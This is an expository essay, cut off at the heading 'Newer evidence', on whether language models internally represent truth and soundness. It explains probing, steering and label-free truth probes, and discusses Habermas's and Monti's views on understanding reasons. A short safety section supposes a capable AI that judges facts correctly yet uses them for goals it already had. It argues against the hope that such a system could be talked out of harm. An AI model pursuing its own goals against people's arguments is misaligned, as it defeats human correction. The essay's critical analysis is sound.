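# Whether Language Models Internally Represent the Truth and Soundness of the Text They Process

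## How a property such as truth is read from a model's internal states

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. To make each prediction, a model internally computes long lists of numbers. Since the early 2020s, researchers have searched these numbers for signs of whether a statement is true, whether its source is trustworthy, and whether an argument is sound. They have found such signs but disagree about what they mean. The model may assess text in something like the way a person does, or the numbers may only track features of text that make the next word easier to predict. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held, decades before these systems existed, that nobody can understand a reason without judging whether it is good. If he is right, a model that does not judge reasons does not understand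 them either.

Suppose a model processes the sentence "The capital of France is Rome, as any atlas shows." The claim is false, but the sentence cites a source that people rightly trust about capitals. It also implies an argument: whatever every atlas shows is true; every atlas shows that the capital of France is Rome; therefore the capital of France is Rome. The argument is valid, but its second premise is false. A signal inside the model could correspond to the falsity of the claim, the reliability of the cited source, or the validity of the inference from a false premise.

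### Truth, logical validity, soundness and reliability

Truth is a property of single statements, such as "The capital of France is Paris", while logical validity is a property of arguments. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. A valid argument can therefore have false premises. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) gives an example: all canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats. This argument is valid, provided that canines exist, but its conclusion is absurd.

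An argument is sound if it is logically valid and its premises are true. "All labradors are canines; all labradors are dogs; therefore some dogs are canines" is sound. Bertolazzi and colleagues also give this example: no dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore some dogs are canines. This argument is easy to mistake for a good one because all three statements are true, but it is invalid because the premises don't support the conclusion. Studies of this kind call a conclusion plausible if it is true in the actual world, whatever the argument for it.

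Source reliability is how often what a given speaker or document says is true. An atlas that lists 200 capitals and gets 196 right is 98 percent reliable on capitals, but its four errors are still false. Habermas's term "validity claim" refers to what a speaker implicitly vouches for in saying something, and has little to do with logical validity.

### From text to hidden states

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary coming next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" gets a high probability and "Rome" a low one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, typically billions of numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. Developers usually add later training stages that reward helpful answers, but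 the basic objective has no term for truth.

Between the tokens and the probabilities lie the layers, often several dozen of them. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying models' internals, write the update for a standard layer in a form that comes down to this:

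new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately and often supplies stored facts. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. In a large model it has thousands of entries, and a single entry may not mean anything on its own. Much of this research therefore assumes that a model encodes a property as a direction in the space of hidden states, so that a hidden state further along the direction represents more of the property. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings and has known counterexamples.

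The reading also depends on which token's hidden state is used. In the usual models, a hidden state depends only on its own token and those before it. The state over "Rome" can therefore reflect the claim but not the later appeal to the atlas, while the state over the closing full stop can reflect the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, take their readings at that full stop, after experiments in which they transplanted hidden states from one sentence into another to see which transplants changed the model's true-or-false answer. When they read the last word instead, the states sometimes differed mainly according to what that word was, so statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether or not they were true.

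### Probes and the difference in means

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from hidden states. A researcher runs labelled statements through the model, stores the hidden state for each, and fits the probe to the labels without changing the model. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold.

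The simplest way to get the weights is the difference-in-means method. Average the hidden states of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

direction = mean of true examples − mean of false examples

A toy model with two-number hidden states shows the whole procedure. The numbers are invented.

| Statement | Label | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid is in Spain | true | (4, 1) | 11 |
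| Oslo is in Norway | true | (5, 3) | 12 |
| Cairo is in Egypt | true | (3, 2) | 7 |
| Madrid is in Norway | false | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Oslo is in Egypt | false | (2, 4) | 2 |
| Cairo is in Spain | false | (0, 3) | −3 |

The true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones (1, 3), so the direction from the false mean to the true mean is (3, −1). A statement's score is 3 times its first number minus its second. The midpoint of the two means, (2.5, 2.5), scores 5, which makes 5 a natural threshold. A new statement, "The capital of France is Rome", has hidden state (2, 3) and scores 6 − 3 = 3. This is below 5, so the probe classes it as false.

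The common alternative is logistic regression, which searches for the weights that best separate the labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark point out that if the model encodes some other feature along a direction that overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid the interference. The tilted direction separates the examples well but no longer matches the direction along which truth varies. A difference in means avoids this problem if the other feature is equally common among true and false examples. To classify new statements of the same kind, they add a correction based on how the hidden states spread around their means, which restores the useful part of the tilt.

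The labels also determine what the direction represents. Marks and Tegmark label statements by the facts, while Bertolazzi and colleagues label each argument by the model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct, because they want to capture the model's own judgment. The two directions will be nearly the same where the model is nearly always right, but they can differ elsewhere.

A probe's score on its training examples is weak evidence that it detects truth, because it may have fitted quirks of those examples. Researchers therefore test it on statements held out of training. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, for instance, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train on 70 percent of a set of statements about animals and test on the other 30 percent. In a harder, cross-topic test, researchers train the probe on one topic, such as cities, and test it on another, such as the meanings of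 Spanish words, where anything it learned specifically about cities won't help.

The usual measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a probe gives three new true statements the scores 9, 6 and 4, and three new false ones 5, 2 and 1. Eight of the nine possible pairs are in the right order, since only the pair of 4 and 5 fails, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the probe still separates true from false statements on the new material, but tends to score the false ones higher. AUC ignores the threshold for calling a statement true, so a probe can order a new topic perfectly and still, with its old threshold, call every statement in it true. Bao and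 colleagues count any AUC above 0.5 as successful transfer to new material, which is a low bar.

### What a good score leaves open

A high AUC shows that the hidden states contain information about the property. This is a weak finding, because the hidden states contain nearly everything about the text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that a standard model gives different texts different final hidden states for all but a vanishingly small set of parameter values. They also give an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input from the hidden states at one layer. Similarly, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that a model's word vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does.

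*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) explains that if a representation preserves its input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A probe that contained its own atlas, for example, could recover the sentence from the hidden state, look up France, find Paris and report "false", using only its own knowledge of geography. Researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which are too simple to do much of the computation themselves. When a linear probe succeeds on topics it never trained on, the model's hidden states must already be arranged so that the property is easy to read.

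Even a simple probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's states, so Hewitt and Liang devised a check. They trained probes to read parts of speech from a model called ELMo, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every word had a random but fixed tag, which a probe can solve only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3 percent and 92.8 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. Because the network could memorise random tags so well, its high score on the real task is weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

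*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, notes that this control suits properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply it to whole sentences. Because truth is a property of whole sentences, two other controls fit it better. The first is to shuffle the labels. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of models trained on small formal tasks, probes with shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50 percent baseline on a yes-or-no task where the real probes scored above 99.9 percent. The second is to probe a model with random parameters, which has learned nothing. When Bao and colleagues did this with their animal statements, four kinds of probe reached AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on the randomised model and 1.0 on the trained one, so the probes alone had not produced the separation.

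None of these controls detects a cue that merely correlates with truth. In the toy table, the false statements have a higher second number on average than the true ones, 3 against 2. Suppose that number tracks sentence length and is unrelated to truth. The direction (3, −1) still gives it weight, so a long true statement with hidden state (3, 6) scores 9 − 6 = 3 and is classified as false. Shuffling the labels would not have revealed this, because it breaks their link to length as well as to truth. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives a real example, in which a probe for grammatical category may succeed by identifying the specific word instead of its category.

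To test whether a probe relies on a cue other than the property itself, researchers can hold that cue fixed or break its link with the property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) holds position fixed. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when transplanted elsewhere. States from early steps work more often than those from late steps, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC exceeds the control's by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. A truth probe might instead detect probability, since true statements tend to be more probable text. Marks and Tegmark break that link with negation. After "The city of Paris is not in", their model assigns the highest probability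 of any country to France, which would make the statement false.

Even a probe that reads exactly the right property does not show whether the model uses that property, because a hidden state can carry information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

### Changing the hidden state

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers intervene. Steering means adding a direction to the hidden state while the model is processing text, and seeing whether the output changes:

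changed state = original state + strength × direction

In the toy model, the state for "The capital of France is Rome" was (2, 3). Adding (3, −1) at strength 1 gives (5, 2), which scores 13 and is well on the true side. The later layers then continue from (5, 2). If the model would have answered "false" to a question about the statement and now answers "true", the direction influences the answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues measure this influence with steering power, the share of examples whose answer flips when they push each example's state toward the opposite of the model's original answer.

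A researcher can also remove the information by subtracting from each hidden state its component along the direction. This turns (2, 3) into (1.1, 3.3), which scores 0. Every other statement also scores 0 after the subtraction. If the model then gets worse at some task, the removed information had been contributing to it.

Belinkov's review includes two early experiments of this type, with different results. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a model's hidden states, and the model improved on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech and found that the model could predict almost as well without a property that probes read easily. However, Barez and colleagues observe that a model may hold the same information in several places, so unchanged performance after a removal does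 not prove that the model ignored the information. *Refit the Probe* also states in its subtitle that removing a single direction is not a test of necessity.

Steering a model's internal state along one direction may shift several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses in ordinary operation. A direction that works on one kind of text may also fail on another. Barez and colleagues conclude that successful steering is evidence of causal influence but does not explain the behaviour.

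### Three questions

A property is decodable if a probe can read it from the model's hidden states. Whether the model uses the property to produce its output is a separate question, as is whether the model takes a position on the claim.

Philosophers also distinguish between decodability and use. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three criteria for saying that hidden states represent a property. The states must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the states to misrepresent the property. Harding includes the third criterion because a representation should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. If a model treats "The capital of Australia is Canberra" as false, we want to be able to say that a hidden state misrepresented the sentence's truth.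 *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts criteria close to Harding's for information and use but omits misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves.

A model could meet all of Harding's criteria and still take no position on whether a claim is true. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates a proposition from the attitude a system has towards it. A person can believe, hope or merely suppose that it is raining, and the proposition is the same each time. Similarly, a model might carry a usable signal that "The capital of France is Rome" is false, and use it to predict that a correction will follow, without rejecting the claim in any further sense. Chalmers grants that probes, backed by interventions, can support attributing belief-like states to a model, but sees no obvious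 way to extend this approach to other attitudes.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four standards for counting a model's internal state as a belief. The state should match the facts reasonably well (accuracy), be consistent across related statements (coherence), work the same way across subject areas (uniformity), and guide what the model does (use). Accuracy is not enough by itself. Neither is coherence, because many structures inside a model will be roughly coherent by chance.

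All four standards can be tested experimentally, and none requires the model to have reasons. An evaluative stance in Habermas's sense is a position of one's own, whether yes, no or undecided, taken in light of reasons. If a belief-like state is enough for such a stance, better probes and interventions might settle whether a model has one, but if a stance requires more, the question would remain open even if all those experiments succeeded.

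## The view that judging a claim takes a participant who answers for it

On Habermas's theory, understanding what someone says already involves judging it, and only a participant in conversation can do that, someone who can accept or reject what is said and who owes others reasons when they ask. A belief-like state would not be enough. Habermas developed the theory for people and never applied it systematically to generative AI. The philosopher Paolo Monti has done so, but his application inherits the theory's problems, which arise even when it is applied to people.

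### Knowing what makes an utterance acceptable

A common theory of meaning holds that you understand a sentence if you know what would make it true. The philosopher Michael Dummett objected that for many sentences nobody can find out whether they are true, although people know what would justify asserting them. He therefore tied meaning to justification. Habermas (1998), in *On the Pragmatics of Communication*, extends this idea from assertions to everything people do with language, including requests, promises and confessions. In his view, we understand a speech act (an utterance treated as an action) when we know what makes it acceptable, and we know this when we know what kinds of reasons the speaker could give for it.

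Maeve Cooke, who edited Habermas's collection, gives the example of an airline steward who asks a passenger to stop smoking. The passenger understands the request if she can work out what might justify it, such as other passengers' discomfort or an airline rule against smoking. If she expected the steward to justify it by saying that it was raining outside, she would not have understood the request, even though she knew what all the words meant.

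A speaker vouches for three things at once, which Habermas calls validity claims: that what she says is true, that she is right to say it under the norms that apply, and that she is sincere. He identifies them by asking how many ways a hearer can reject an utterance as a whole. Suppose a speaker says, "I will sign the contract tomorrow in Tokyo." A hearer can object that nobody could get to Tokyo by then, which disputes the truth of what she assumes. The hearer can also object that she has no legal authority to sign, or that she must be joking. Usually a speaker makes only one of these claims openly and leaves the other two implicit.

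A hearer's yes counts as agreement only if the hearer is free to say no and says yes for reasons, so a speaker can't simply cause agreement. When a bank robber shouts "Hands up!", the teller obeys because of the gun, and in Habermas's terms a power claim has replaced a validity claim. Similarly, an experimenter who steers a model's "no" into a "yes" has changed the answer without giving the model a reason, so the experiment can't show whether the model responds to reasons.

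### Why understanding a reason means weighing it

In *The Theory of Communicative Action*, Habermas (1984) argues that nobody can describe the reasons a speaker could give while staying neutral about their quality. An observer can describe a falling stone without taking sides, but describing a reason requires understanding it, which means understanding why it is or isn't a good one.

The case for this view is roughly that a reason supports a conclusion by way of an argument, even if the speaker leaves most of the argument unspoken. To see something as a reason, the interpreter has to reconstruct the argument and follow it, which means checking each step against some standard of what supports what. She has only her own standards to start from, and while she is using them she can't regard them as mere local habits. If the speaker's standards conflict with hers, she must either revise her own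 or conclude that the speaker's were limited, and either way she has passed judgement, at least implicitly.

Suppose a detective says, "The butler did it, because the mud on his shoes is still wet." A listener who sees no connection between wet mud and murder can repeat the sentence word for word without understanding the reason. Once she works out that the rain began only after the butler claimed to have gone to bed, she sees how the mud could count against him. She will also have noticed how strong the reason is. The wet mud shows that the butler went outside and lied about it, but not that he committed murder. It is hard to see how she could have grasped the connection without noticing its strength.

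The argument depends on a difference between reasons that are sound and reasons that people merely consider sound. "Sound" here means good in general, and covers reasons for norms and feelings as well as for factual claims. Doctors who bled patients with fevers had reasons that their colleagues accepted. A historian who reads enough medical textbooks can establish that the reasons were accepted, but not that bleeding helped. Habermas uses this distinction against the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who wanted to replace the idea of a valid argument with that of an argument we hold to be true at this time. Habermas replies that Rorty's observer could not even recognise an argument as one unless she had learned, by taking part in arguments herself, what it is to claim something that goes beyond local agreement.

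This difference raises a difficulty for language models because they learn from text, which records what people accepted. A model could in principle master the category of "considered sound" completely by learning to predict which reasons the people in a given document will find convincing. Habermas's theory implies that this ability would not yet amount to understanding the reasons.

### Can one understand a reason and take no side?

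Historians seem to explain people's reasons without judging them, which Habermas rules out. A historian of medicine can explain that doctors bled patients because they thought fever came from an excess of blood, without agreeing or disagreeing. The philosopher Thomas McCarthy raised this objection, arguing that even if an interpreter may have to take some attitude to the reasons, she can abstain.

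Habermas answers that abstaining from judgment is also a position one takes for reasons. More often, he thinks, it is a sign that the interpreter has stopped interpreting too early. As long as we can't say how Aristotle's explanations of nature relate to Newton's, we don't quite know in what sense Aristotle wanted to explain anything, and by staying neutral we are in effect admitting that we don't yet understand him.

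The reply works for the historian of medicine, who is not entirely neutral. To present the doctors' reasoning as reasoning, she has to see that their conclusion follows from their premises. If an excess of blood causes fever, for example, then removing blood should relieve it. She has assessed the argument's validity but not its soundness, because she has set aside whether the premise is true. Habermas elsewhere describes a similar attitude, in which a hearer sees that another person's reasons are good ones given that person's preferences, without making them her own.

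But if a yes, a no and an abstention all count as positions, it is hard to say what wouldn't, and the thesis risks being true by definition. It keeps some content only if we separate two kinds of abstention. A juror who has followed both sides and finds the evidence evenly balanced is undecided, while one who slept through the trial has no position, although both give the same answer when the judge asks. Similarly, a probe score halfway between true and false could mean that a language model has weighed the considerations for and against a statement and found them balanced, or that it has computed nothing about the statement's truth, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

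Other critics, including the sociologist Jeffrey Alexander, charge that Habermas confuses understanding a claim with agreeing to it. The simple form of this charge fails because Habermas distinguishes the two. He holds that a speaker aims first to be understood and then to have the claim accepted, and that a hearer can understand it perfectly and still reject it. He insists only that understanding and agreement are connected, because a person who didn't know that assertions are meant to win agreement would not know what an assertion is.

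A more serious version concerns action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, Habermas's theory of society rests on the claim that the commitments people make in speaking carry over into what they do next. But a hearer can understand a demand without accepting any reason to comply. Habermas responded by distinguishing weak from strong communicative action. In the weak kind, people rely on one another to tell the truth and mean what they say. If a colleague announces that she is leaving tomorrow, you can take her seriously without sharing her reasons for going. In the strong kind, people also recognise common norms that limit which goals each may pursue, as when a friend keeps a promise that has become inconvenient.

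Joseph Heath raises a deeper objection. Dummett's theory is attractive because it helps explain how people understand new sentences, by building up the conditions for asserting a sentence from the meanings of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Heath's point that this explanation doesn't extend to what a speaker does with a sentence. "The ice is thin" can be a remark or a warning, though its parts are combined the same way in both cases. Heath concludes that only the truth claim may be constitutive of meaning. If so, one can understand an utterance without knowing how anyone would justify its claim to normative rightness. Habermas later described truth as the model for validity and rightness as only analogous to it, but according to the encyclopedia entry, he never explained the analogy.

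On Habermas's original view, understanding depends on three validity claims, and researchers who look for signals of truth are examining one of them. If Heath is right, understanding depends on that claim alone.

In a 1996 essay, Habermas also concedes that some sentences serve purely to represent facts, with no speaker trying to convince anyone, and that knowing what would make such a sentence true is enough to understand it. The statements in a typical probing dataset are much like this. Nobody asserts "The city of Paris is in France" to the model or backs it with a reason. By Habermas's account, a model could therefore understand the sentence without taking a position on it. He adds that this use of language only suspends the link to conversation, which returns as soon as someone questions the statement. To find out whether a model takes positions, researchers would need texts in which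 people make claims, give reasons and answer objections.

### What human readers do

*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Daniel Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone, 1990) tested whether people evaluate statements as they read them. The researchers told participants that they were learning Hopi words and showed them statements such as "A monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone then sounded and participants had to press a button, which interrupted any processing still under way. Afterwards they had to say which statements had been true. The interruption did not impair their memory of true statements, which they identified correctly 55 percent of the time without it and 58 percent with it. For false statements, it lowered accuracy from 55 to 35 percent, and participants more often called them true.

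Following the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, Gilbert and colleagues concluded that readers accept a statement when they first understand it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. If readers instead understood a statement neutrally and only then marked it as true or false, an interruption should have damaged memory for both true and false statements.

In a second study, *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993), Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone had participants read crime reports in which red text marked the false statements. The false statements made the crime look worse for some participants and milder for others. Participants who could concentrate recommended prison terms of 7.03 and 6.03 years respectively. Those who had to watch for a particular digit while reading recommended 11.15 and 5.83 years, even though they knew that red meant false.

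But readers could not check the claim about monishnas for themselves. In *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read*, Tobias Richter, Sascha Schroeder and Britta Wöhrmann (2009) used statements that people could judge from their own knowledge. Their first two experiments showed that readers with relevant knowledge rejected false statements efficiently, even while doing a second task. In the third, participants saw sentences one word at a time and only had to judge whether certain words were spelled correctly. Although the task did not involve judging truth, a false sentence interfered with answering "yes" to a correctly spelled word. The fourth experiment also found that true sentences interfered with answering "no".

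These results give Habermas limited support. Richter and colleagues found that readers evaluate statements while comprehending them, which fits the idea that understanding and evaluation are hard to separate. But the participants evaluated single statements, not reasons, and did so involuntarily, whereas Habermas's yes or no is a position that the hearer is free to take or refuse. The automatic check also compares a statement with what the reader already believes. Someone who had grown up believing that the sun circles the earth would presumably stumble over the true statement and read smoothly past the false one. In Gilbert's experiments, the interrupted readers initially accepted statements without weighing any reasons for them.

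Automatic checking is therefore not an evaluative stance in Habermas's sense, though it may lead to one. A reader who notices that something seems wrong can stop, look for the reason, and decide whether the text or her own belief is mistaken. A truth signal in a model's hidden states is much more like the effect that Richter and colleagues found than like a juror's verdict. But people show no considered judgement in the first fraction of a second either, so its absence at that stage doesn't distinguish models from people.

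### Monti's case against language models

*AI Enters Public Discourse* (Monti, 2024) was an early attempt to apply Habermas's theory to language models. It describes them as authors whose text is original but whose ability to communicate derives from the people who wrote their training data. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) revises this account and calls them "linguistic machines". The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of it. Monti draws a parallel distinction for communication and argues that chatbots perform communicatively, since they answer, explain and correct themselves, but lack the competence behind such performances in people.

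The argument has two main premises. The first is that speakers can raise validity claims because they share a lifeworld, Habermas's term for the background of practices, relationships and convictions that people take for granted when they talk. Each kind of claim depends on a relation to some part of this background: truth claims on experience of the natural world, rightness claims on social relationships between equals, and sincerity claims on inner states that a speaker's actions can confirm or contradict. Monti holds that language models have none of these. The second premise is that a communicative agent can reflect on the rules it follows and change them in response to reasons, whereas developers set a chatbot's rules from outside. If they ban certain words, the chatbot can't use those words, contest the ban or revise it.

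Part of the first premise describes how models work, and that can change. On truth, Monti argues that a model has no direct access to the world to check its claims. This fits a system that only turns text into text, but it fits less well when the model can consult a database, run a calculation or read a camera image, and withdraw a claim that fails the check. Learning from text also doesn't by itself disqualify anyone from judging claims. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia learned it from a teacher or a book and have never been there.

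The claim about sincerity is partly a claim about consciousness. Monti says that models have no subjective states, but the argument doesn't establish this. Sincerity could be defined less strictly, as a match between what a system asserts and what its internal states represent as true. Researchers can investigate this match without settling whether the system has experiences.

The case of rightness is different because here the premise defines a participant. In Habermas's account, people become responsible speakers by growing up in a linguistic community whose members recognise one another as answerable for what they say. Reading a model's hidden states could not show whether it has this standing. A law student can't hand down a verdict, and examining her reasoning more closely wouldn't change that, but she can still assess a case, perhaps as well as the judge does. Similarly, models may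 make assessments even if they have no standing in the community of speakers. Habermas could reply that the student already belongs to that community in every other respect, and that she learned to assess cases by arguing with people who held her to what she said. That reply concerns how humans acquire the ability and leaves open whether it could arise in another way.

The example of the banned words confuses a filter on a chatbot's output with an inability of the model to assess the ban. A journalist under censorship can't print the forbidden word either, but may have excellent arguments against the rule. Chatbots can certainly write such arguments. The harder question is whether an argument changes the standards by which a model goes on to judge. In ordinary use, a conversation doesn't change the model's parameters, although the model may respond differently while the argument remains in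 its context. This premise, too, is mostly about how present systems work, and experiments can test it.

Monti also concentrates on models as speakers. The 2024 paper quotes Habermas's claim that nobody can understand reasons without passing judgement on them, but applies it to the human reader, who has to treat a chatbot's text as if its author had reasons. If the claim is applied to the model as a reader, then either the model evaluates the reasons it processes or it doesn't understand them. Monti's premises point to the second option, but someone impressed by a model's ability to find the faulty step in an unfamiliar argument could accept Habermas's claim and conclude that the model must be evaluating the reasons.

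### From using language to heeding reasons

The choice matters for safety because of an argument that would be reassuring if it worked. According to this argument, a system that uses language well must understand reasons, which requires evaluating them, and to judge a reason good is to be moved by it. A highly capable AI would therefore be open to moral argument, and people could talk it out of doing harm.

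Even if we grant the first two steps, the third fails for reasons Habermas himself gives. He writes that agreement about facts requires people only to take those facts into account in what they do next, and doesn't affect how they choose their goals. A burglar and a homeowner can agree, on the same evidence, that the alarm is broken, and the homeowner may then arrange a repair while the burglar plans a break-in. An AI could likewise judge every factual claim correctly and use the results to pursue the goals it already had. To be moved by reasons about which goals to have, it would need to take part in strong communicative action, and judging truth doesn't guarantee that it will.

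A defender of the argument might appeal to another of Habermas's theses, that the strategic use of language is parasitic on the cooperative use. On this view, liars succeed only because people generally expect the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most commentators think Habermas failed to prove this thesis, although some, including Heath, think better arguments might support it. Even a proof would not help the argument, because if lying depends on a general practice of honesty, then not everyone can lie all the time, but any particular speaker can still be a liar.

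### Four tests

Habermas's view implies more demanding tests than whether a probe can separate true statements from false ones. The first is whether a system can tell what is valid from what people merely accept. Researchers could use cases where the two differ, such as a popular belief that specialists know to be false, or a document whose characters all agree on a mistake. But the researchers' own labels are also only what they accept, so they can test a system only on errors that somebody has already discovered, and must extrapolate to the rest.

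A system should also adjust its confidence in a claim according to the reasons for and against it. Suppose a text names the capital of a little-known province and cites an atlas. If the system then learns that the atlas is a novelty edition full of deliberate mistakes, its confidence in the claim should drop. If it learns that the atlas has a green cover, its confidence should not change. If a second, reliable atlas confirms the claim, its confidence should recover. A system that passed many such tests with unfamiliar material would be tracking what supports the claim and not just how the text sounds.

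Someone can respond in this way by working out what somebody else would conclude. An actor can learn how a flat-earther reasons and raise every objection a flat-earther would, without believing any of it. Holding a judgement as one's own means keeping it when the speaker, audience or role changes but the reasons stay the same, and relying on it when deciding what to do.

To answer for a judgement, a system should, when challenged, give the considerations that actually led to its verdict, and if it concedes a mistake, it should apply the correction to related questions. Experiments can test this part. The other part is responsibility, which depends on whether others can hold the system to what it said. Monti assigns this responsibility to people for now. Those who bring a model's text into a public debate should disclose where it came from and be ready to defend its claims, while developers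 and users share the responsibility more widely. On the strictest reading of Habermas, a model that passed every other test would still take no position of its own until it could bear some of that responsibility.

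## The view that models judge the statements they read

Many researchers who study hidden states hold that a model judges a statement if processing it produces an internal state that depends on whether the statement is true, and the model then uses that state to produce its output. Unlike Habermas, they don't require that anyone hold the model answerable for its judgment.

A model that has to continue a physics textbook or a railway timetable will predict better if it can tell true statements from false ones, so there is some reason to expect it to represent whether a statement is true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* argues that a model trained only to predict may still do more than predict, because a system's goal doesn't settle how the system reaches it. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, and people came to track the truth about many things as a result. Experiments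 are needed to find out whether language models have done the same.

### The founding experiments

People can label only the statements whose truth they know, and they make mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for truth without telling their probe which statements were true. They relied on a rule of logic, that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's hidden state for each. To stop the probe from simply detecting the last word, they subtracted the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and did the same for "No". The probe then gave each text a probability of being true, and training adjusted the probe to reduce the sum of two penalties:

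consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe trained on this loss alone could assign 0.5 to every answer, so the confidence loss penalizes that. Suppose the probe assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The consistency loss is then 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04, for a total of 0.05, whereas assigning 0.5 to both answers gives a total of 0.25. But a probe that swaps the two numbers, and so rates cats as probably not mammals, also has a total loss of 0.05. The method can therefore find a direction with truth at one end without identifying which end that is. Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever orientation fitted the facts better.

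Across five models and ten sets of questions, the label-free probe was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias towards particular answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent, so the label-free method missed much of the available information. Burns and colleagues also found that the method carried over between tasks. Probes trained only on whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative averaged 71.8 percent across the tasks.

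They also placed wrongly answered questions in front of the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's accuracy did not fall (it went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent). Correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop in the model's accuracy may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than from the model imitating mistakes it recognized.

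Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) trained probes on statements labelled true or false, such as "Penguins can fly". Herrmann and Levinstein report that in their retest these probes classified over 80 percent of common facts correctly but failed on statements with negations.

Neither study showed that a model uses the information. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) tested this by trying to change a model's answers to TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The attention part of each layer is made up of separate units called heads. In LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, a probe on the best single head distinguished true answers from false ones with 83.3 percent accuracy. Li and colleagues selected the heads with the most accurate probes and, while the model was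 writing, shifted those heads' outputs along the difference-in-means direction towards true answers.

In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the share of true answers rose from 32.7 to 66.6 percent. The better-known figures, 32.5 and 65.1 percent, are a combined score for answers that are both true and informative. The combined score matters because a model can avoid every falsehood by replying "I have no comment". In Vicuna, another model trained to follow instructions, the share of true answers rose by 33 points but the combined score rose by only 22.5, so part of the improvement came from giving less informative answers.

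The truth direction raised LLaMA's combined score from 30.5 to 42.3 percent, while a random direction raised it only to 31.2. The directions from TruthfulQA also raised the model's score on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, from 35.7 to 40.2 percent. The effect therefore extended beyond misconceptions, though it was much smaller on MMLU.

Marks and Tegmark studied simpler statements and asked whether one direction could separate true from false statements on unrelated subjects. They trained probes on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean. In LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, every type of probe they tried classified more than 95 percent of the Spanish statements correctly. The truth direction also seemed to be more general in larger models. True "larger than" statements separated from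 false ones in the opposite direction to "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion model.

To intervene, they showed the model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for it to label. They added the truth direction to the hidden states at the end of the third statement and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between the labels. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled a false statement TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-in-means direction learned from statements about cities moved false Spanish statements 0.85 of the way to true. Subtracting the direction moved true statements 0.97 of the way to false.

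### Newer evidence

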